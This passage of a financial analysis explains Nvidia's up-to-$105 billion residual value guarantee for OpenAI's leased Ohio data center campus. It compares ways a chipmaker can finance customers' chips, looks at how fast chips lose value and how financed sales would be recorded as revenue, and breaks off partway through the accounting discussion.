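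| Chips | Not covered | Not covered |

### What the companies agreed

Nvidia disclosed the deal in an 8-K, the form US-listed companies use to report major events between quarterly reports. The filing describes "multiple residual value guaranties", as quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026). The Next Web compares the structure to a car lease in which a guarantor pays the difference if the returned car is worth less than expected.

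Nine days later, Nvidia published the contract's standard form alongside its quarterly report. Each lease has its own guarantee. The first 4.25 IT gigawatts are spread across nine data centers, so the guarantees average about $11.7 billion each.

Each guarantee is between Nvidia and the landlord, a subsidiary of SB Energy. According to the contract's opening clauses, the landlord agreed to the lease only on the condition that Nvidia signed. An SB Energy affiliate set the same condition for its agreements to buy electricity and pay for transmission upgrades. Without the guarantees, SB Energy would have risked having an empty building and large power bills.

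OpenAI's own guarantee comes before Nvidia's. The tenant is an OpenAI affiliate, and its parent company guarantees everything the affiliate owes under the lease. This matters because a subsidiary created to hold a lease may have few assets of its own. Nvidia redacted the parent's name, but it is presumably OpenAI Group PBC, which the quarterly report names as the affiliate's owner.

In return for Nvidia's support, the contract requires each building to use only Nvidia's designs for AI computing hardware for at least 20 years from the start of its lease. The quarterly report mentions "limited exceptions" but doesn't list them.

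Nvidia is also putting $1.5 billion into SB Energy. The Information had reported that Nvidia was considering as much as $3 billion, half on signing and half when SB Energy listed its shares. The Next Web treats the $1.5 billion as the first half. In its announcement, Nvidia wrote that it would invest the money "now", which fits that reading, but it did not mention a second payment.

### When the guarantee takes effect

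Each guarantee generally starts when the lease for that building does, which Nvidia expects to happen in phases between 2028 and 2030. The quarterly report puts the first phase in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which runs from about February 2028 to January 2029.

SB Energy can claim a loss only after a lease has started and the building has met a set of "ready-for-service" conditions. If OpenAI defaulted after a lease began but before the building was ready, SB Energy would have to finish the building before Nvidia owed it the shortfall. If SB Energy decided that finishing made no economic sense, it and Nvidia could agree to abandon the building, and the guarantee would end.

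This leaves most of the construction risk with SB Energy and its lenders. The July proposal was reported to cover construction debt, so lenders may have expected protection as soon as they released the money. Under the August contract, a lender cannot automatically make Nvidia repay the loan on a half-finished building. Nvidia may still owe something, because the contract defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment" (RFS stands for ready for service). Nvidia redacted what the payment includes, and the readable clauses do not show who would pay it.

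### From a default to a payment

Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI's affiliate became insolvent or still had not made required payments after all grace periods ended. In either case, SB Energy would also need to have the right to terminate the lease and intend to do so. A late rent payment alone would therefore not oblige Nvidia to pay. Nvidia may pay the missed amount to keep the lease in force, but does not have to.

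Once those conditions are met, SB Energy sends Nvidia a notice. Nvidia then has a limited time to check that the default is real, and must cover certain payments in the meantime. Before that time runs out it can choose to:

- take over the lease, or name another company as the new tenant
- require SB Energy to look for a replacement tenant
- require SB Energy to put the property up for sale
- let the lease end
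- put off the decision for up to a year while covering certain costs

The Next Web says SB Energy must first try to find a tenant at the same price and may sell only if that fails. The published contract instead lets Nvidia choose between re-letting and selling. However, the detailed rules for both are redacted and may include similar price conditions.

The choice is valuable to Nvidia because the best response depends on the market. If another AI company wanted the building immediately, Nvidia could name that company as the tenant and owe no shortfall. If demand had collapsed, a quick sale might lock in a large loss, so Nvidia might prefer to wait a year. But waiting would cost it money every month, and the market might not recover in time.

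SB Energy must also spend the security deposit and any available debt reserve on outstanding lease costs before asking Nvidia to cover them. While it seeks payment from Nvidia, it must also seek payment from OpenAI's parent and claim any insurance for lost rent. Whatever it collects from them reduces Nvidia's maximum liability dollar for dollar, and anything it collects after Nvidia has paid goes to Nvidia.

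### What Nvidia would owe

Suppose OpenAI defaults when the guaranteed minimum value for a group of buildings is $20 billion. If SB Energy sells the buildings and receives $15 billion after the costs of the sale, Nvidia owes the remaining $5 billion.

In this invented example, Nvidia would owe nothing if the sale brought in $22 billion and $12 billion if it brought in $8 billion. The contract follows the same principle, with no payment due unless the calculation produces a loss. The State of AI describes the same shortfall as the difference between the guaranteed minimum value and whatever a new lease or a sale recovers.

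The actual formula is redacted, and it could matter a great deal if SB Energy found a new tenant instead of a buyer. Suppose the new tenant agreed to pay $1.5 billion a year for ten years, or $15 billion in total. Money due later is worth less than money today, so at a discount rate of 6 percent, the payments are worth about $11 billion now. Nvidia's shortfall would then be about $9 billion instead of $5 billion. The contract includes a discount rate, presumably for calculations like this one, but Nvidia redacted the percentage.

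The guaranteed amount should also fall as OpenAI pays rent. If a $20 billion guarantee fell evenly over 20 years, it would be $10 billion after ten. A sale for $15 billion would then leave Nvidia owing nothing, but the same sale in the first year would cost it $5 billion. Nvidia's risk is therefore greatest soon after the buildings open, when OpenAI would also be making its first large payments for chips.

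Nvidia might never have the full $105 billion at risk at once, because the buildings open in stages. For example, if a third of the guarantees began in each of 2028, 2029 and 2030, and each third fell by 5 percent of its original amount a year, the total would peak at about $100 billion. The peak is only slightly below the full amount because the buildings are due to open within about three years of each other.

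One clause limits the total for all the guarantees to $105 billion, which is a good measure of the guaranteed shortfall but may not include everything a default could cost Nvidia. Another clause limits liability under each guarantee to a scheduled amount "plus" an item that Nvidia redacted, and some payments for lease costs do not count toward the limit. Nvidia could also choose to take over a lease and pay the rent itself. In its quarterly report, Nvidia warns investors that it might assume long-term lease obligations and bear continuing costs.

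### OpenAI's promise to pay Nvidia back

OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for whatever Nvidia pays out, so in the example with a $5 billion shortfall, Nvidia would have a $5 billion claim on OpenAI.

The Next Web points out that such a claim would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. If OpenAI's creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would get back $1 billion and lose $4 billion. Nvidia warns that it may not recover the money promptly or in full.

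OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia protects Nvidia fairly well if OpenAI can pay but no longer wants the site, and poorly if OpenAI is bankrupt. Suppose rents fell and OpenAI could lease similar buildings elsewhere for half the price. It might be tempted to abandon Ohio if Nvidia had to bear the loss, but because OpenAI would still owe Nvidia the shortfall, leaving would save it much less.

### Does it cover the buildings or the rent?

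Nvidia says its support covers "defined portions of lease and power payments" and includes a residual-value commitment. The Next Web, however, wrote that Nvidia was backing the value of the buildings and not OpenAI's rent. In Reuters, Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* describes the support more broadly as a guarantee to help OpenAI lease the data center.

The contract supports Nvidia's description. The Next Web is right that the main payment depends on how much value SB Energy can recover. If OpenAI stopped paying rent, SB Energy would normally find a new tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia would pay the difference between the proceeds and the guaranteed minimum. Under an ordinary rent guarantee, if OpenAI stopped paying $1 billion a year, Nvidia would pay that amount instead.

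The guaranteed minimum includes power and transmission costs as well as the data center itself, so it covers more than the buildings. Nvidia must also cover some payments due under the lease if it delays choosing a remedy. If it takes over the lease, Nvidia or the company it chooses becomes responsible for the rent.

The distinction between a residual value guarantee and a simple rent guarantee also matters less than it seems, because a data center's value depends mainly on the rent someone will pay for it. If market rents fell by half, a buyer would offer much less for the building, and Nvidia would lose money under either guarantee. The larger difference is that a residual value guarantee gives SB Energy a reason to find a new tenant or buyer before collecting, while a rent guarantee might let it leave the building empty and keep collecting from Nvidia.

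The August guarantee is therefore best described as a promise of minimum value, with limited support for lease and power payments after a default. It does not make Nvidia responsible for all of OpenAI's rent.

### How the guarantee could end early

The Next Web lists three ways for a guarantee to end: OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, OpenAI ends the lease under the lease's terms, or 20 years pass. The contract lists nine, three of which are redacted. A guarantee also ends if OpenAI replaces it with a letter of credit or similar promise from a highly rated bank or insurer, if a replacement tenant has a good enough rating, or once the shortfall has been paid.

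Nvidia redacted the rating that OpenAI would need. Nvidia says it is helping because AI labs lack investment-grade financing capacity, so the required rating may be investment grade, but it could be higher or lower.

Under these terms, the guarantee would end early if OpenAI does well. If OpenAI earned the required rating in 2031, for instance, Nvidia would be released after a few years of risk on most of the buildings. If OpenAI's finances stayed weak, which is when Nvidia would most want to be released, Nvidia could remain responsible for up to 20 years. After Nvidia's release, SB Energy would bear the risk of a fall in OpenAI's rating, unless a redacted clause reinstates the guarantee.

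It is less clear whether Nvidia would keep its exclusivity after an early release. The requirement to use Nvidia hardware lasts at least 20 years from the start of the lease, but it appears in the same contract that ends when OpenAI earns its rating. At that point the contract releases Nvidia from its obligations, but the readable text includes no similar release for SB Energy and OpenAI. A separate agreement between Nvidia and a party whose name is redacted may settle the question.

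### What happened to the chip financing?

BTW Media's *Nvidia in talks over $250bn OpenAI Ohio guarantee* described both July proposals while they were still under negotiation. By the end of August, the companies had signed a contract for the guarantee, but Nvidia had not announced one for the chip financing.

Nvidia's August 17 announcement covers the site, the lease, the guarantee, exclusivity and the investment in SB Energy. In it, Nvidia names OpenAI as the customer for the computing capacity but doesn't explain how OpenAI would pay for the hardware. In a Q&A published the same day, Nvidia said the deal was not circular financing because "OpenAI will pay the lease". That answer addresses the rent but not who will finance the chips.

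The quarterly report of August 26 is better evidence, because one of its notes lists Nvidia's large commitments and guarantees by type. The note lists $366 billion of commitments for supplies, cloud services, data center leases, equity investments and capital spending. A further $56 billion covers agreements with smaller cloud companies and leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to others. The note includes the Ohio guarantees, even though Nvidia signed them after the quarter ended, but it lists no loan or lease for OpenAI's chips in Ohio. If Nvidia had signed a $350 billion commitment by then, its omission from the note would be very surprising.

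Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, gave investors a similar account of the Ohio deal. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* quotes her describing support for land, power and the building shell, and separately the revenue Nvidia might earn from the chips. She did not describe any financing for those chips.

In its quarterly report, Nvidia attributes part of a rise in unpaid customer bills to longer payment terms for some customers on large orders. It describes these customers as investment grade. OpenAI has no such rating, so the longer terms are unlikely to be an early version of the Ohio chip financing.

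Nvidia's planned financing platforms with Wall Street firms do not cover the chips either. In its August results, Nvidia listed them separately from the Ohio site and described them as "subject to definitive agreements".

### Nvidia's right to keep equipment on the site

One section of the guarantee contract would make chip financing easier. It deals with "Guarantor Property", meaning equipment that Nvidia or an affiliate owns and keeps in the building.

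SB Energy gives up any claim to this equipment, including the right to seize it if OpenAI doesn't pay rent. Nvidia may enter the building, after giving notice, to inspect, repossess, remove or sell its property, though not by public auction. If the equipment is lost or damaged, OpenAI must pay the replacement cost unless Nvidia caused the loss or damage. The building's lenders must also respect these rights.

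These terms would suit a lease in which Nvidia owned the chips and OpenAI paid to use them. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia could take back billions of dollars of equipment without first having to argue with the landlord or the landlord's bank about who owned it. The right to repossess especially suggests a lease or a sale on credit, because those are the arrangements under which companies normally repossess goods.

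But the section does not require Nvidia to own any equipment there, or OpenAI to lease any. Lawyers often provide for arrangements that never happen, and Nvidia might want to protect a few test systems. The section also would not protect outside investors who owned the chips through a special-purpose vehicle that was not an Nvidia affiliate. They would need their own agreement with SB Energy.

The section is good evidence that the parties considered having Nvidia own equipment at the site, but weak evidence that they still planned to finance $350 billion of chips that way.

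### Why the chips could have been left for later

Nvidia may still have been considering a chip deal in August, although it did not sign one. SB Energy needed the leases and the guarantee to raise money for buildings that take years to build. OpenAI does not need most of the chips until those buildings are ready, beginning in 2028. It could also get better terms by waiting, if its revenue grew and lenders became more comfortable with it.

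Nvidia may also have come to prefer outside lenders for at least part of the chips. Because investors were worried, it had already shrunk a guarantee that might never cost it anything. A direct loan of up to $350 billion would have put more money at risk, and sooner. No August document confirms that Nvidia had made this choice.

A binding agreement would be hard to keep private. US-listed companies generally have four business days to report a major new contract or financial obligation on Form 8-K, as Nvidia did with the guarantee. If Nvidia committed to financing hundreds of billions of dollars of chips, the terms would most likely appear first in an 8-K. An agreement between OpenAI and outside lenders might not appear there, because it might not commit Nvidia to a large obligation.

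A change of chief executive at Nvidia would not undo the August guarantee. The guarantor is the company, the contract binds its successors, and Nvidia cannot transfer its obligations without the landlord's consent. New management would have much more freedom over what Nvidia had not yet promised, including whether to use the option on the other 3.75 IT gigawatts and whether to finance the chips.

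## In what ways can a chipmaker finance its customer's chips?

A chipmaker can lend its customer the purchase price, lease out the chips itself, sell them to a special-purpose vehicle that leases them out, guarantee another lender's loan, or buy shares in the customer and let it spend the money on chips. The July reports did not specify which of these Nvidia was discussing for Ohio. The choice determines who owns the chips, when Nvidia gets its money, and who absorbs any losses first.

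In what is usually called vendor financing, a seller helps a customer buy its products by lending to it, leasing to it or guaranteeing its debts. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) compares Nvidia's recent plans to GMAC, the lending arm through which General Motors financed car sales.

To compare the structures, suppose a customer wants $10 billion of chips and stops paying after two years, when the used chips would sell for $4 billion. These figures are invented and leave out interest.

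### A direct loan

Nvidia could deliver the chips in return for the customer's signed promise to pay $2 billion a year for five years. The customer would own the chips, but Nvidia could take them if the payments stopped. If they stopped after two years, Nvidia would have collected $4 billion and would still be owed $6 billion. If it then took the chips and sold them for $4 billion, it would lose the other $2 billion.

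A down payment would reduce that loss. If the customer paid $2 billion upfront and borrowed $8 billion, it would owe $4.8 billion after two years, and Nvidia would lose $0.8 billion.

A chipmaker can give its customer more time to pay, which is the mildest form of seller credit. Nvidia already does this for some investment-grade customers. A Hudson Labs summary of Nvidia's results describes the change as increased use of financing arrangements. A few extra months would not help a customer that needs years to pay.

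### A lease from the maker

In a lease, Nvidia keeps ownership and the customer pays rent. When the lease ends, the customer returns the chips, renews or buys them.

Leasing exposes Nvidia to a fall in the chips' value even if the customer never misses a payment. Suppose the rent is $1.6 billion a year for five years, or $8 billion in total. Nvidia then needs to sell the used chips for $2 billion to collect the full $10 billion. If newer models have cut their value to $500 million, Nvidia ends up $1.5 billion short. With a loan, the customer would bear that drop.

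If the customer defaults after two years, Nvidia has collected $3.2 billion in rent and owns chips worth $4 billion, which together are $2.8 billion less than the sale price. But an owner can usually recover its property more easily than a lender can seize a borrower's, although a bankruptcy court may delay both.

OpenAI and Nvidia have considered a $350 billion chip lease before, as TipRanks described in October 2025. It is unclear whether they signed it, but they may not have, because OpenAI would then have had less reason to negotiate another $350 billion of financing nine months later.

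### A special-purpose vehicle that leases out the chips

With a vehicle, outside investors can take over most or all of the risk:

1. Investors put $4 billion into a new company, and lenders add $6 billion.
2. The company buys the chips, and Nvidia receives the full $10 billion on delivery.
3. The company leases the chips to the customer.
4. The rent repays the lenders first, and the investors keep whatever is left.

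If the vehicle repays its debt evenly over five years, it still owes $3.6 billion when the customer defaults. Selling the chips for $4 billion repays the lenders in full and leaves $0.4 billion for the investors, who lose most of their money. Nvidia loses nothing unless it bought shares in the vehicle or promised to support it.

xAI has obtained chips this way. Press reports put its planned vehicle at $20 billion in total, including the $12 billion of debt. Fintool's *Apollo Deploys $7 Billion to Finance Nvidia GPUs for Musk's xAI* (2026) describes what followed. The investment firm Apollo closed a $3.5 billion deal in January 2026 and was completing a $3.4 billion loan in February. Both finance chip-leasing vehicles that another investment firm, Valor Equity Partners, manages.

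The two deals total $6.9 billion, a little over half of the planned debt. They may be part of the $20 billion plan or a replacement for it. Either way, investors have funded this structure, but $350 billion would be about 50 times the total of these two deals.

### A guarantee of someone else's loan

Here an outside lender provides the $10 billion, and Nvidia promises to cover the lender's losses. Nvidia receives the full price on delivery, and the customer or a vehicle owns the chips. In the example, the lender is owed $6 billion, recovers $4 billion from the chips and collects the remaining $2 billion from Nvidia.

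Nvidia therefore loses the same amount as it would under a direct loan, but it has had the money from the sale for two years instead of waiting for installments. The customer should also pay less interest.

Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, completed a $35 billion deal of this kind with Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone in 2026 and backstopped most of the debt to attract investors, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Apollo structured the deal to keep the borrowing off Broadcom's balance sheet. Blackstone has since sounded out investors for another transaction of more than $30 billion.

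A chipmaker can also support a customer's income instead of its debt. According to Fortune (2026), Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in August that Nvidia guarantees minimum payments to some smaller cloud companies. A cloud company can show this guaranteed income to a lender even before it has found enough customers.

### Buying shares in the customer

Nvidia can also invest $10 billion in the customer, which then spends the money on chips. The customer owns the chips and has no loan to repay, so it is less likely to run out of cash. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back as revenue, so in effect it has traded $10 billion worth of chips for shares in the customer.

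Those shares could become worth far more than $10 billion. But if the customer fails, its creditors are repaid before its shareholders and have first claim on the chips, so Nvidia could lose the whole $10 billion.

OpenAI and Nvidia announced a plan of this type in September 2025. Newsio (2025) reported that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion at a time. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI negotiated it largely between themselves, without bankers. Investing in stages would have let Nvidia limit its losses if OpenAI's prospects worsened.

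The companies still had not signed a final agreement in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia warned in a filing that there was "no assurance" it would complete the investment on the expected terms, or at all. It ended up with the $30 billion stake that Quartz reported. The $100 billion plan remained an unfulfilled memorandum in late September 2026, according to *英伟达(NVDA.US)5000亿美元AI融资局复盘* (2026), a review on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

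Nvidia (2026) reported that its non-marketable securities, mostly stakes in private companies, rose from $22.3 billion in late January to $43.4 billion in late April. The $21.1 billion increase fits a large investment in OpenAI, but it is less than the full $30 billion, so Nvidia may not have paid all of it by then, or other holdings may have shrunk.

The table compares the five structures. The last column measures Nvidia's loss against the $10 billion sale price.

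| Structure | Owner of the chips | Who takes the first loss | When Nvidia receives cash | Nvidia's loss in the invented default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loan | Customer | Nvidia, after any down payment | In installments | $2 billion |
| Lease from Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia | As rent | $2.8 billion |
| Special-purpose vehicle | The vehicle | The vehicle's investors | On delivery | None |
| Guarantee of an outside loan | Customer or vehicle | Nvidia, up to the guarantee's limit | On delivery | $2 billion |
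| Shares in the customer | Customer | Nvidia and the other shareholders | On delivery, after paying for the shares | Up to $10 billion |

Companies often combine these methods. For example, a vehicle can buy the chips with borrowed money while the chipmaker guarantees part of the debt. Nvidia proposed a similar arrangement in August 2026.

### The August plan to raise $500 billion

The program that Nvidia (2026) announced on August 10 has a target of more than $500 billion. It is based on memorandums of understanding, which are preliminary agreements, with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The partnerships still depended on final contracts.

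Nobody had signed a deal by the time the plan was announced. Goldman, Blackstone and Apollo had spent months trying to arrange debt deals for buyers of Nvidia chips, with slow progress. Huang then decided to announce the plan, according to Advisor Perspectives, partly to assure Nvidia's shareholders that startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic would find the money to buy its products. Nvidia told the original partners only days beforehand that the other three firms were joining. The $500 billion target had no deadline and combined deals already under discussion with forecasts of demand.

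The special-purpose vehicles would borrow some of the money from private lenders, but they would need so much that they would also have to sell bonds to the public, many of them worth tens of billions of dollars each. The collateral would be some combination of the chips and the customers' contracts to pay for computing.

Each firm would assess deals separately and ask Nvidia for an allocation, Axios reported. Insurers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds would probably end up holding much of the debt. Turning many lease payments into bonds in this way is called securitization. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, likened the plan to the start of the mortgage-backed securities market in the 1970s. Those securities later played a part in the 2008 financial crisis.

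Nvidia says it would decide project by project whether to add its residual-value support of up to 25 percent. Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advice firm deVere, asked why Nvidia needed to guarantee the resale value of its own hardware if demand was so strong, 金融界 reported. The guarantee could make sense even with strong demand, because Nvidia decides when to release new chips, and each new generation lowers the value of the old one. Lenders cannot control or easily predict those releases. If Nvidia shares the loss, it has less reason to make its old chips obsolete quickly, which makes its forecasts more credible to lenders.

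Nvidia's shares closed down 2.86 percent on the day of the announcement. The annual cost of five-year insurance against Nvidia defaulting on its debt rose to as much as 77.2 basis points, or about $77,000 per $10 million of debt. Debt investors became less worried once Huang made clear that Nvidia's support would not exceed 25 percent.

A person familiar with the plans told Brush and colleagues that the first deals would reach the market within months. A review in 金融界 seven weeks after the announcement named no completed deal. A private loan could have closed without publicity, but a bond sale of tens of billions of dollars would have been hard to miss. The $100 billion OpenAI plan also began as a preliminary agreement, and Nvidia ended up investing less than a third of that amount. The $500 billion is best treated as a target until the firms sign contracts.

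### What the plan could look like in Ohio

None of the accounts of the August plan connects it to PORTS-Pike. Nvidia says the $500 billion is not "a commitment to a single customer", and $350 billion for one OpenAI site would use 70 percent of it. The figures below are therefore only illustrative.

If Nvidia supported 25 percent of a $350 billion chip deal, its maximum exposure would be $87.5 billion. This would be in addition to its exposure under the August guarantee, which is capped at $105 billion.

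If the 25 percent means that Nvidia guarantees the chips will be worth at least a quarter of their purchase price after five years, investors could count on $87.5 billion from the used chips. OpenAI's rent would have to repay only the other $262.5 billion. Before interest, the rent would be $52.5 billion a year instead of $70 billion, and Nvidia would take on the risk that the chips lost value faster than expected.

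This guarantee would not necessarily protect investors if OpenAI stopped paying in year two. They would have to find another customer for the chips, or Nvidia would have to promise more than a minimum value at the end.

Raising the rest would also be difficult. The investment firm Ares Management counted 26 AI-related financings over 12 months, totaling $573 billion, according to 金融界. Financing the Ohio chips would take about 60 percent of that amount, all of it dependent on one customer. Deliveries would probably be spread over several years, which would make the money easier to raise.

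### How long do chips keep their value?

The rating agency KBRA notes in *AI Compute Financings* that a chip can keep working long after customers stop wanting to pay much for it, because newer chips can deliver more computing for the same electricity and make older ones uncompetitive. KBRA's central question for lenders is whether customers would keep using the old chips at an attractive price once the first contract ends.

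Nvidia argues that they would. Its A100 chip, introduced in 2020, is still in commercial use six years later, and customers are still signing multi-year contracts for it. Nvidia expects its economic life to approach ten years. It also points to rising rents for the newer H100:

| Nvidia's figures for renting an H100 | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | 38 percent |
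| On demand, median | $2.00 (October 2025) | $2.70 (June 2026) | 35 percent |

The rents are the stronger evidence because they show what customers will pay. The H100 was about three years old when this series began, and a newer generation, Blackwell, was already available. Huang had joked in 2025 that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, nobody would take the H100's generation even for free, but customers still pay to rent H100s.

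But the figures cover only five to eight months of unusually strong demand. They leave out the H100's first three years, so they don't show how far rents had fallen before October 2025. Nvidia also gives no rental price for the A100, the chip that matters most for a claim about ten-year lives. An owner may keep an old chip running because the chip is already paid for, even if it earns little more than the cost of its electricity.

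Skeptics told Advisor Perspectives that record demand was inflating chip values and that the building boom could later produce too much computing power. Rents could then fall just as lenders needed to find new customers.

Nvidia also puts rents for the B200, a newer Blackwell chip, at $5.30 to $7.05 an hour, so an H100 at $2.70 earns roughly 38 to 51 percent as much. This gap is especially important in Ohio, where the power supply limits how many chips OpenAI can run. OpenAI might replace chips that still made money because new ones could earn more from the same electricity. The old chips would then be worth whatever a buyer with spare power would pay.

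Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, is much more pessimistic than Nvidia about how long chips stay useful. He argues that companies should not spread the cost of chips over five to seven years when a new generation arrives every two or three. He estimates that the largest cloud companies will understate depreciation, the yearly charge for their equipment's loss of value, by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. But an old chip can still have value after a new one is released, as the H100's rents show. Burry's argument is stronger as a warning about what could happen once computing is no longer scarce.

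Independent estimates fall between the two. Columbia Business School puts the useful life of chips that back securitized debt at four to six years, with a high risk of obsolescence and limited resale value. Lenders commonly want repayment within three to five years. Cautious lenders want to be repaid while the collateral is still valuable, so these terms don't prove that chips are worthless after five years, but they do suggest that few lenders are willing to rely on Nvidia's ten-year figure.

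The loan's length matters because the debt has to fall about as fast as the chips' value. The next table shows a hypothetical $10 billion purchase financed entirely by a loan with equal principal repayments. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| End of year | Owed on a five-year loan | Owed on a seven-year loan | Chips' value if they lose 20 percent a year | Chips' value if they lose 35 percent a year |
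|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

If the chips lose 20 percent of their value a year, they are always worth at least as much as the borrower owes on the five-year loan. If they lose 35 percent a year, a default at the end of year two would leave the five-year lender about $1.8 billion short. With the seven-year loan, the gap would reach about $3 billion in year three. Lenders can protect themselves by requiring a down payment or larger early repayments, and Columbia Business School lists front-loaded repayment as typical of chip-backed securities.

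The same rates show what Nvidia's support could cost in the Ohio illustration. Chips that lost 20 percent of their value a year would be worth about 33 percent of their price after five years. That is above the guaranteed 25 percent, so Nvidia would owe nothing. At 35 percent a year, they would be worth about 12 percent, and Nvidia would owe about $47 billion on a $350 billion purchase. Nvidia would owe money if the chips lost more than about 24 percent a year.

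The available evidence supports lending against chips for up to about five years, with rapid repayment at the start, but it is too thin to support much longer loans. Even over five years, the chips would be only a backup source of repayment. KBRA's *AI Credit* concludes that credit quality depends more on how durable the cash flow is than on the hardware alone, and in Ohio that cash would have to come from OpenAI.

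## What would the financing do for Nvidia's GPU sales?

The financing could pay for about one full set of Nvidia chips for PORTS-Pike, equal to about nine months of Nvidia's revenue at its latest sales rate. The August guarantee has already made Nvidia the site's chip supplier, so the financing would mainly affect how soon OpenAI could fill the buildings with its chips. The structure of the financing would determine when Nvidia recorded the sales and when it received the cash.

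### How many chips would $350 billion buy?

Nvidia estimates that each generation of systems in the first 4.25 IT gigawatts will bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* (Burke, 2026), written for the research firm Futurum, derives the same range per gigawatt. At that rate, all 8 IT gigawatts would bring in $282 billion to $376 billion per generation.

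For an 8-gigawatt campus, the reported $350 billion works out to about $44 billion per gigawatt, which is within that range. The July reports used 10 gigawatts, which would lower the figure to $35 billion per gigawatt, at the bottom of the range. The amount therefore looks like the price of equipping the whole campus once, although the Journal's sources did not explain how they arrived at it.

With about 1.5 million GPUs in the first 4.25 gigawatts, Nvidia's estimate works out to $100,000 to $133,000 in revenue per GPU. This is more than the price of the chip alone because it includes processors, networking and other equipment that Nvidia sells with its GPUs. Each GPU and its share of the other equipment would use about 2.8 kilowatts.

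The price of a full set depends heavily on the generation. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, gave revenue per gigawatt for three generations in the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The last row of the table is hypothetical and uses a figure that Aaron Rakers, a Wells Fargo analyst, suggested on the same call.

| Generation | Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt | One set for 8 IT gigawatts |
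|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $18 billion | $144 billion |
| Blackwell | $25 billion | $200 billion |
| Vera Rubin | $40 billion | $320 billion |
| A later generation (hypothetical) | $60 billion | $480 billion |

Jensen Huang, then chief executive, told Rakers that revenue per gigawatt would rise after Vera Rubin, but gave no number. OpenAI will probably install a later generation, Vera Rubin Ultra or Feynman, in the first Ohio buildings. If the price reached $60 billion per gigawatt, $350 billion would equip about 5.8 gigawatts, or 73 percent of the campus.

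### How large would the sales be for Nvidia?

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. The Ohio chips would be worth about as much as the revenue from three such quarters, but Nvidia would sell them over several years.

The table shows how sales of $44 billion per gigawatt might be spread between 2028 and 2030, when the first 4.25 gigawatts are due to open. The schedules are all illustrative, and amounts are in billions of dollars.

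| Schedule | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4.25 gigawatts, in equal thirds | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| First 4.25 gigawatts, with 0.8 gigawatts in 2028 and the rest split evenly | 35 | 75 | 75 |
| All 8 gigawatts, in equal thirds | 117 | 117 | 117 |

The second row is the most realistic, since OpenAI expects only about 800 megawatts in 2028. The pace in the third row is too fast unless construction speeds up, because OpenAI expects to finish the campus in 2032.

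Even $117 billion a year would be a modest share of Nvidia's sales if its forecasts hold. Revenue for fiscal 2027 would be about $424 billion, based on the first three quarters and Nvidia's $130 billion outlook for the fourth. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, now expects revenue to grow roughly 75 percent in fiscal 2028. That would bring annual revenue to about $740 billion before the first Ohio building opens. The most realistic schedule would add $35 billion to $75 billion a year, or 5 to 10 percent of that total.

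Nvidia has also said it could sell OpenAI roughly $600 billion of computing equipment through 2030. That figure already includes most of the Ohio chips, so adding $350 billion to it would count them twice. Nvidia puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts, rising to about 16 if Nvidia extends its Ohio arrangement to the rest of the campus, which would make Ohio half of the total. If the $600 billion covers all 16 gigawatts, it averages $37.5 billion per gigawatt, or $300 billion for Ohio. But OpenAI would then have to equip the whole campus by 2030, two years before it expects construction to end.

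It is harder to say how much of this revenue Nvidia would earn only because of the financing. In August Kress expected supply to limit Nvidia's sales at least through fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. While other customers want every chip Nvidia can make, financing one buyer affects who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells. The Ohio deliveries would begin just after that period. If supply had caught up with demand by then, the financing could produce sales that Nvidia would otherwise lose. If chips were still scarce, Nvidia would be extending credit to OpenAI for chips that another company might have bought with cash.

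### When does a financed sale count as revenue?

Under US accounting rules, a company generally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, even if the customer pays later. The Financial Accounting Standards Board sets these rules, mainly in its revenue standard, Topic 606, and its lease standard, Topic 842.

**Collectability.** Before recording a sale, Nvidia would have to judge it probable that OpenAI would pay substantially all of what it owed. Accountants commonly read "probable" as a chance of about 75 to 80 percent or more. OpenAI wouldn't need an investment-grade rating, but Nvidia would need good reasons to believe that OpenAI could and would pay.

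Nvidia is not allowed to count its ability to repossess the chips when it makes this judgment. It might persuade a lender by arguing that another customer could use them, but that argument would not help here. If OpenAI failed the test, Nvidia would generally record the payments it received as a liability instead of revenue, even after delivering every chip, until the test was met or other strict conditions applied.

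**Loans.** If OpenAI passed the test and bought the chips with a loan from Nvidia, Nvidia would record the cash price as revenue on delivery and the interest as separate income over the life of the loan. If the credit were interest-free, Nvidia would record less revenue, because part of the payments would be treated as interest. For example, $10 billion paid in five annual installments of $2 billion is worth about $8 billion on delivery at an interest rate of 8 percent, so Nvidia would record roughly $8 billion of revenue and $2 billion of interest.

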